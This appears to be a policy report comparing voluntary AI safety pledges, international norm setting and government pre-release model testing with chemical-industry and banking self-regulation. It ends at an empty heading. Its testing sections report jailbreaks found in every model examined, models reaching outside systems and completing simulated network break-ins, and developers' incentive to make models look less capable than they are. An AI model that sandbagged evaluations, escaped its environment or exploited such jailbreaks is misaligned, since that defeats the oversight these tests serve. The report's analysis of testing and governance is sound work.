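The decline varies by company. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranks developers by how much they disclose. Among the six companies it scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top. A company's good record when it makes a pledge is evidently a poor guide to its record two years later.

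### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term President Trump prefers for AI. Several of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

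- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

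The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord sets no penalty for a company that omits a layer, and nobody is responsible for enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the accord involves no legal obligation, and its delegation to auditors and board members happens under arrangements that each company makes for itself.

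Two people close to the negotiations read the accord differently. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord partly supports Amodei, since it says the measures might eventually become laws or regulations. Sacks also has a point, because senior executives put their names to specific controls, and a later failure to have an outside auditor would be embarrassing in a way that a failure to "advance safety" would not.

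The accord does ask several companies to change. The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Its reviewers found no independent audit at Anthropic, no formal audit at Google DeepMind and no audit or oversight body of any kind at xAI. OpenAI's leaders could override the company's safety advisory group, and Meta's framework gave the board no power over model releases. If the signatories have since filled those gaps, the accord may have had an effect.

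It will be hard for outsiders to tell whether companies are complying with the accord. The evidence in the most recent index ends almost four months before the signing, so it provides a baseline but no test of compliance. Under the accord, auditors and internal teams report to a committee of the board, so a company could build all four layers without the public learning what the auditors found. The 2023 commitments had the same weakness.

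### The chemical industry's record

The chemical industry has the longest-studied voluntary safety program. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in the industry collapsed. The main US trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. For more than a decade members assessed their own progress, and the association required no outside certification.

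Researchers could judge the results because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the Toxics Release Inventory, which shows how much of each listed chemical larger industrial plants release each year. A 1986 law requires the plants to report these figures, whether or not their companies belong to Responsible Care.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used these data to follow more than 3,000 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to start out dirtier than non-members. Emissions fell across the industry, but members did not improve faster than the rest, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor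 performers can join for the reputation and then do little.

Companies that join may differ from others in ways that affect their later emissions, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They predicted membership from firm-level characteristics, which they assumed did not otherwise affect an individual plant's pollution. Members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable non-members' plants. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year over the same period. Nobody can fully test the assumption behind the estimate, so the evidence that membership made pollution worse is weaker than the evidence that it brought no visible improvement.

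The program may have done better at preventing accidents. A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. The likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbors bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Sharing good safety practices helps companies that already want fewer explosions, but it doesn't give them a reason to spend money on cutting emissions.

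The EPA's 33/50 program, launched in 1991, was also voluntary but far more precise. The agency asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and they chose their own targets and faced no penalty for missing them. Reported releases and transfers had fallen by more than half by 1994, a year early.

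Economists still dispute how much of this the program caused. The baseline was three years older than the program, so cuts from 1989 and 1990 counted toward the target. Companies that had not joined also reduced their releases. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) adjusted for differences between the chemical companies that joined and those that did not, and still found that joining led to a significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) excluded two of the 17 chemicals, which the law was already phasing out because they damage the ozone layer, and found that the apparent benefit disappeared in several industries. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) attributed the reductions to a trend independent of the program.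 The 50% reduction is therefore a poor measure of what the pledge achieved, and the true effect may have been small.

The disclosure law may itself have caused some of the emissions cuts. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA first released the data, in 1989. The data was new to investors, and managers had a new reason to care about emissions before the EPA asked them to join 33/50.

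### What the more successful pledges had in common

Mandatory emissions data exposed the failure of Responsible Care but did not prevent it. The program relied on the same inventory as 33/50, yet its members did no better than their competitors. Without the inventory, the industry could have cited its falling emissions as proof that its codes worked, and nobody could have shown that non-members were cutting theirs at least as fast.

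Precision helped companies keep their pledges, at least when they had promised something simple. The Seoul promise set a deadline and called for a visible result, and it probably led some companies to write frameworks they would not otherwise have written. METR compared three such policies in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. California's law cannot explain most of that increase, because several companies published around the Paris deadline, months before the law passed. But legal pressure seems to have influenced later revisions. xAI (2025) updated its framework on December 30, two days before the California law took effect, and stated in it that the framework complied with the law.

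Publishing a document is easy, however, whereas pausing development could make a company lose its position in the market. Most signatories eventually kept their promise to publish, though compliance was late and patchy. Four leading companies weakened their promises to pause as their models grew more capable, which is when those promises were most likely to matter. A company that reduces accidents in its own plants benefits even if its rivals do nothing, but one that pauses development benefits much less unless its rivals pause too.

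Khanna and Damon found that companies joined 33/50 partly to avoid the costs of mandatory rules and legal liability. The 2026 accord offers less of that incentive at the federal level. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A signatory that neglects its audits has little reason to expect a federal law in response, although state laws still apply.

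AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. A pound of a chemical means roughly the same thing at every plant, whereas AI companies choose their own tests, thresholds and definitions of risk. To create a comparable record, every large developer would have to report at least a few figures in the same way, whether or not it had signed a pledge.

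## Setting shared norms and technical standards

Regulators can compare reports from different AI companies only if the companies define their terms the same way. So far, most of these definitions have come from bodies that cannot make anyone use them. Governments also use such bodies to agree on limits that cost someone money, which is harder. Voluntary norm setting has worked well for definitions, but its record on limits is mixed. The best evidence on limits comes from finance, where two committees without legal authority have changed the law in most of the world.

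### How a definition became law

The definition of an "AI system" in the EU's AI Act began in an expert group at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that publishes economic research and policy recommendations. The OECD formed the group in 2018 with more than 50 specialists from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. OECD member governments adopted the resulting non-binding principles in May 2019, along with a definition of the systems they covered. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles based on the OECD's, which were also non-binding.

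By 2023 the definition was out of date. It assumed that humans define a system's objectives, and its list of outputs left out "content", such as generated text and images. Member countries approved a revision that November to keep the principles relevant and technically sound (OECD, 2024). The timing mattered because negotiators were about to settle the AI Act. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reports that the OECD expected the EU to use the new wording.

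The EU did so with small changes. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 countries separate from the EU, did the same in its convention on AI.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Outputs listed | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | Same as OECD 2023 | Same as OECD 2023 |
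| Infers from input how to produce outputs | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts after deployment | Not mentioned | To varying degrees | May do so | To varying degrees |

California's frontier AI law defines AI in much the same language. The OECD also borrowed from the EU. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, counted content as an output of AI, and the OECD later added content to its own definition. The EU dropped the list of programming techniques that the draft had used to define AI.

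The definition spread because it is easy to copy and inventing another one causes trouble. A company that sells software in several countries would rather find out once whether its product counts as AI. A broader definition brings more products under regulation, but most of those affected are better off with a common definition they somewhat dislike than with several incompatible ones.

The OECD's definition of an AI system needed more detail once fines depended on it. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that split the definition into seven elements and explained which simple software falls outside it. The OECD had never had to settle such borderline cases, because nobody faced consequences for how their software was classified.

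The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and European standards committees translate these into procedures that engineers can follow. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but using the officially recognized ones is the easiest way to comply, because the law then presumes that a company meets the requirements those standards cover.

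Relying on voluntary committees has drawbacks, however. The EU had to postpone some of the Act's requirements through amendments that took effect in July 2026. Teige (2026), in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*, reports that Norway's digitalization ministry cites late technical standards as one reason, along with late guidance and slow arrangements for national supervision. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, also note a general concern that civil society has little involvement in developing standards. This is less acceptable when a statute relies on a standard than when companies can ignore it.

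### What governments have agreed on since 2023

Governments have held a series of summits on AI, each ending in a declaration without legal force.

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI; support for an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU, without China (ministers) | Company safety pledges; plans for a network of AI safety institutes |
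| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organizations, including China but not the US or UK | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organizations, including the US and China | Voluntary principles and playbooks on skills, energy and other topics |

Support for summit declarations grew as they focused less on AI's dangers. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two organizations initially backed the New Delhi declaration, and found no concrete commitments in it. The count later reached 91. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* lists a workforce playbook and guiding principles on energy-efficient AI among the declaration's contents. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week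 "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Downs and colleagues' point about treaties also applies here, since a declaration with fewer demands is easier to sign.

Of the summits, Bletchley seems to have done the most to change what governments do. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, and the scientific report has become a regular series, the *International AI Safety Report*. But Britain had set up the team that became its institute months earlier, so the summit probably sped up work like this more than it started it. It is hard to point to anything developers do differently because of the Paris or New Delhi texts.

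The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, took a more practical approach through its Hiroshima process. In October 2023 it published a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, with eleven actions such as testing models before release and reporting on their limits. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. Twenty organizations had responded when the OECD analyzed the answers later that year in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). The common questions make companies easier to compare, which the White House commitments and the Seoul pledges did not. But companies choose whether to answer, and nobody outside the companies checks the answers, so the reports are weak evidence that the code changed what companies do.

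The United Nations has the widest participation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarize research without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. The dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write that the panel released a preliminary report there, with evidence of human rights violations and growing harm to children and women. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. Hickok and colleagues see growing international agreement in these developments, but they work for an advocacy group that had proposed such a panel, and the initiatives are too new to have results.

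China has built its own organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, and mentions no G7 member. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

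WAICO is based on a treaty, but it is not a regulator. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body meant to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chinese government mostly presents it as a way to help developing countries build and use AI. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), the spokesperson tied membership to capacity building and said that every country has the right to the means for independent AI development. WAICO could spread safety practices to countries that lack specialists, but it is less likely to restrain the companies developing the most advanced AI. Its members were still setting it up in November.

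### A binding convention with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe's convention is the main attempt to put general AI norms into a binding treaty. It opened for signature in September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join. Its parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. The duties are broad. For instance, each party must ensure that "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" are in place, but largely decides what is adequate.

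The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government need only "address risks and impacts", and it declares how it will do so. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this treatment of companies partly to the treaty's origin in Council of Europe negotiations.

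Three exemptions narrow it further:

- A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions.
- National defense is outside the treaty altogether, because the Council of Europe's own statute excludes it, as the European Commission (2025) notes.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is outside it too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

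The research exemption matters most for frontier models because it excludes much of what a developer does before release. The treaty arguably still covers a test in which a model breaks into outside systems, but no court has ruled on this. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law told SecurityWeek that the obligations were "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) raises a similar concern about legal certainty, especially given how much AI private companies build.

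Ratification has been slow. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), shows that 20 countries and the EU had signed by late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified, in May 2026, and it declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, which already binds them. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including at least three members.

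The OECD's non-binding definition has had more legal effect so far than the treaty that borrowed it. Governments made the treaty binding before they had agreed on much, and they protected themselves with vague duties and exemptions.

### Bank capital: the Basel Committee

Capital rules for banks are a harder test of soft norm setting because they restrict profitable behavior. They are written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors from a group of rich countries created at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. The committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors, who now come from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force.

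In its first accord, Basel I (1988), the committee asked internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The weights reflected risk. An ordinary business loan counted in full, a home mortgage at half its value and a loan to a rich country's government not at all, so lending $100 to each required $8, $4 and $0 of capital.

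Banks can earn more on their capital when the capital requirement is lower. Suppose a bank earns 1% on its business loans after all costs. With $8 of capital and an 8% requirement, it can lend $100 and earn $1, a return of 12.5% on its capital. A foreign rival that needs only 4% can lend $200 on the same $8 and earn 25%. Each government is tempted to be lenient with its own banks, and some of the damage from a bank failure falls on other countries. Supervisors therefore face something close to a prisoner's dilemma, and theory suggests that a committee without powers would fail.

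Basel I succeeded partly because two governments could threaten foreign banks' access to their markets. In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a joint capital standard, and other countries feared that their banks would have to meet it to operate in New York and London. Japanese banks held little capital by this measure and needed access to both cities. Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American politicians wanted an international rule so that foreign competitors, above all Japanese banks, would share the cost of stricter regulation at home. On that account, Basel I depended more on market power than on shared views about regulation.

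The committee's membership also helped, because the officials who negotiate in Basel often write or enforce the rules at home and can act under powers they already have. American agencies adopted most of the next major version, Basel III, through their own rulemaking in 2013, and the EU put it into legislation the same year. Investors came to read capital ratios as a sign of a bank's health, and the International Monetary Fund and World Bank review countries' supervision against the committee's principles. More than 100 countries eventually adopted Basel I, most of them without a seat on the committee.

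Since 2012, members have also reviewed one another's rules. A team of officials from other countries compares a member's regulations with the Basel text, estimates how much each gap affects banks' capital ratios, and publishes a grade on a four-step scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant". Members often fix gaps during the review, as the Chinese and Swiss authorities did in 2013.

Peer review is less effective when a member departs from the standard deliberately. In December 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", largely because the EU exempts banks from a capital charge on many derivatives they trade with ordinary companies, pension funds and governments. The EU kept that exemption when it revised its rules in 2024. The United States applied Basel II only to its largest banks. Members agreed on the last part of Basel III in 2017 and planned to start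 it in 2022, but the EU began applying most of it in January 2025, and Britain chose January 2027. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks lobbied hard against it, and in September 2024 a senior Federal Reserve official outlined a revision that would have cut the increase for the biggest banks to about 9%.

The standards probably made banks safer. Large international banks' core capital rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% a decade later, although the 2008 crisis had also given investors and governments reasons to demand more capital. A common standard can also spread mistakes. Basel II let banks use their own models to calculate risk. The British Parliament's Treasury Committee recorded in *The Run on the Rock* (2008) that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, raised its dividend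 by about 30% in July 2007, after regulators approved its models under Basel II. Seven weeks later, depositors queued to withdraw their savings.

### Money laundering: lists that banks enforce

A country can profit from being lax about money laundering, because dirty money brings deposits and fees while much of the crime happens elsewhere. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, deals with this through 40 recommendations that no state is legally bound to follow. It has about 40 members, and regional partner bodies extend its reviews to more than 200 jurisdictions. Its main tool is a public list, which a country reaches in stages:

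1. Assessors from other countries grade its laws against each recommendation and judge how well its system works in practice on 11 outcomes.
2. A poor result sends the country to a review group. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, failing grades on 20 of the 40 recommendations were enough.
3. The country normally gets a year to fix the problems.
4. If it makes too little progress, it agrees to an action plan and the FATF puts it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Officials review its progress up to three times a year.
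5. When the country completes the plan, assessors visit to confirm that the reforms are real, and the FATF removes its name.
6. A country with serious failings that does not cooperate can go on the "blacklist", which has included Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF then asks governments to require extra checks on its transactions and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot fine anyone, but Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks punish the countries it lists. When the FATF lists a country, international banks see more risk there and move resources away, which gives its government a reason to reform. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. This works only if banks trust the assessor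 and the listed country competes for foreign capital. Binding law adds to the pressure, since the EU bases its own list of high-risk countries largely on the FATF's and requires banks in the EU to apply extra checks to dealings with those countries.

Listing by the FATF evidently changes countries' laws much faster than it changes conduct. The FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but 97% had low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering in practice.

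Grey-listing can impose heavy costs. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021) estimates from data on 89 emerging and developing countries that it reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki 2016) found a milder effect in bank payment data. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right, but the 7.6% figure is an average over very different economies and probably overstates the effect on many of them.

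Poorer states bear much of this burden. They have fewer lawyers and investigators to carry out an action plan. Foreign banks may also stop serving a small market rather than pay for extra checks, which hurts charities and migrants sending money home as well as criminals. In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and gave the least developed countries up to two years to improve before a full review.

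Powerful countries have less to fear from the FATF's grey list. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on revealing who really owns a company, but the FATF did not list it. The FATF did list Turkey and South Africa, which are members with sizable economies, so it doesn't target only weak countries. But the United States has never been listed, so we don't know whether banks would abandon the country whose currency they depend on.

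### Common methods and common limits

Soft coordination works well for setting norms when the norm is a vocabulary or a test method, and it can work even when institutes disagree about which one to use. Suppose two institutes each have a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon. If both use the same test, the institute whose test it is gains 3 and the other gains 2. If they use different tests, neither gains anything. They will argue over which test to choose, but once they have chosen, an institute that switched to a different test would lose its gain of 2 or 3. A legal duty to use the common test would add little and would make the test harder to update.

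A limit on how capable a model may become, or on which models a company may release, is different because the leading developer loses the most from it. Suppose a common limit would reduce that developer's profits by 4 units. However well an expert group drafts the text, the developer won't join unless refusing would reduce its profits by more than 4 units. In Basel, the penalty for refusing was reduced access to the New York and London markets, and under the FATF, banks impose the penalty. Both regimes were voluntary on paper but backed by enforcement, and both were weakest against the largest economies.

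AI governance has no comparable pressure yet. Cloud companies, insurers or large customers could in principle shun a developer on a public list, much as banks shun a listed country, but they would need an assessor they trusted and alternatives to the developer's models. Listing countries would also work less well than in finance, because the most capable models come from the United States and China, the countries a list would have the most trouble hurting. Agreement on limits therefore probably needs a legal duty within each country and, between countries, either a treaty or a threat that works against the strongest.

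Critics object that soft forums let governments look as if they are governing. A minister can endorse a declaration without taking on any obligation and cite it when voters ask for action. Wallach and colleagues, who favor soft law, partly agree. They write that two earlier initiatives, the Partnership on AI and the Global Partnership on AI, had not got far beyond "verbal support" for international governance. Shared wording can also hide disagreement. Wallach and colleagues point out that the Beijing AI Principles resemble other countries' principles but refer to "harmony" where the others refer to human rights.

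They reply that soft norms give later lawmakers something to build on. They propose five components for international AI governance and think that only one, a body with limited powers to promote compliance, requires a treaty. The OECD definition supports their argument, since legislators on two continents used its wording. The Paris and New Delhi declarations do less well by this measure, because no comparable law has used their text yet.

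Preparation matters more if the chance to legislate comes suddenly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, and governments in a crisis tend to use whatever draft is ready. Without a crisis, binding rules can take a long time. Wallach and colleagues cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a soft text that preceded treaties. The United Nations adopted it in 1948 but did not adopt the two binding covenants based on it until 1966, and they entered into force in 1976.

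## Testing what models can do before release

A government can't run a shared test on a model it can't access. Until release, the developer controls every copy, so officials must either ask for access or have a legal power to demand it. Britain and the United States have mostly asked, and have learned a good deal that way, but neither has settled who may stop a release when a test finds something alarming.

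### From access to a decision

How much testers can learn depends on the access they get. At the weakest level, they can only send requests to the finished model and read its replies, as any customer can. They learn more from a version without the usual safeguards, which shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. Seeing the model's written reasoning and details of the filters around it also helps. A government that has the weights can run the model on its own secure computers, but developers are reluctant to hand them over because nobody can take back a leaked copy.

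Testers also need time. If a model fails at a simulated break-in ten times out of ten, and the attempts are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about once in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A hundred straight failures bring the upper limit down to about 3%. But at 3% per attempt, an attacker who can easily retry has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Testers also spend days finding the tools and instructions that help a model perform best, so a short test tends to understate the danger.

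Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, so evaluators use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or trials in which novices attempt harmless procedures with and without the model. For hacking, they build simulated networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No defenders were watching the network, so the result is a better guide to attacks on neglected systems than on a well-run bank.

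After a result like that, somebody still has to decide whether the danger is acceptable and what to do about it. The developer can add safeguards or wait, and a government may be able to warn the public or block the release. The testers arguably shouldn't make that decision, because a developer has little to lose from helping a tester that can only give advice. If the tester can stop a launch, the developer has an incentive, much like the one Karnofsky described at Anthropic, to make its models look less capable than they are.

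### The British and American record

The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. For every system they tested, its staff found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, although finding one was getting harder. It took them about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In the institute's tests, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

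Some of these findings led to fixes. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The American testing center found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another trick could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that a jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure part of its safeguards.

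These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. The testers do not publish how many weaknesses they reported or how many remain open, so no one can calculate a fix rate from public information. The examples do show that government testers find things the developers had missed. The fixes were also cheap and protected the companies' own customers, and a voluntary arrangement ought to work under those conditions.

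Access has been less reliable. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet let the UK institute test models before release, months after they had welcomed the idea at Bletchley. By the end of that year, British and American testers had jointly examined a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but they cautioned that their time was limited. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers had to test models from months to days. Google gave the UK institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model was public, TIME reported that August, and the institute had no legal remedy.

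The American center, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements greatly widened its coverage, but a company can still stop cooperating.

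CAISI needs no agreement with the developer to test models whose weights anyone can download. In the fall of 2025, it tested DeepSeek's models without the Chinese company's help. With a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This kind of testing always happens after release, when a government can warn users but can no longer recall the model.

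A testing body that depends on executive goodwill is also vulnerable to pressure from its own government. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials have recently been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A statute could specify whom the center reports to, which a testing agreement with a company cannot do.

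### The June 2026 order

President Trump canceled a signing ceremony for an earlier draft order on May 21 because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. That draft gave the government 90 days with a model. The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

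Accounts of the draft conflict on whether companies could refuse. IAPP and O'Brien describe it as voluntary, while The Next Web describes a mandatory review. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, some people involved pushed for a mandatory version, but Trump's adviser David Sacks secured the voluntary one along with the shorter window.

The final text gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive the model early. The White House set the government's access period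 at up to 30 days before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. A developer that offered only three days would still fit the order's description.

The order does not authorize mandatory licensing. Developers still decide when to release a model, and the government cannot veto a release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. The law firm also expects that the terms may appear in government contracts, which would make refusal expensive for a company that sells to federal agencies. Companies seem aware of this. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, describes them pitching safety ideas partly to keep winning federal contracts.

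Officials finished the detailed framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers tests of offensive hacking ability. That leaves out biological weapons and models that pursue goals of their own. An official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was complete but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by October 13, when Conner listed what remained unclear. Among other things, he asked whether a developer in the framework may still share its model with foreign governments. If not, American testing could hinder Britain's.

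Keeping the questions in a hacking test secret is reasonable, since publishing them would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the EU publishes its criteria for classifying AI by risk. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides who meets it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which take no money from developers, check the assessments under security clearance. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the government could use so much discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

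Events ten days after the order made his worry look less theoretical. Five Democratic senators describe them in a letter included in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. On June 12 the Commerce Department used an export-control power to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. After private negotiations, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on June 30. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

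So the government could stop a model, but this power lay outside the testing framework and had no published standard or clear way to appeal. The senators write that officials later described the security concern as a narrow jailbreak finding. British testers had found jailbreaks in every system they examined up to late 2025, so if one jailbreak were enough, the department could have suspended any of them. This gives developers a reason to tell testers less. The government relied on voluntary cooperation to learn about models but could use compulsion to act on what it learned, which is close to the reverse of what the problem requires.

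### The fight over a mandate

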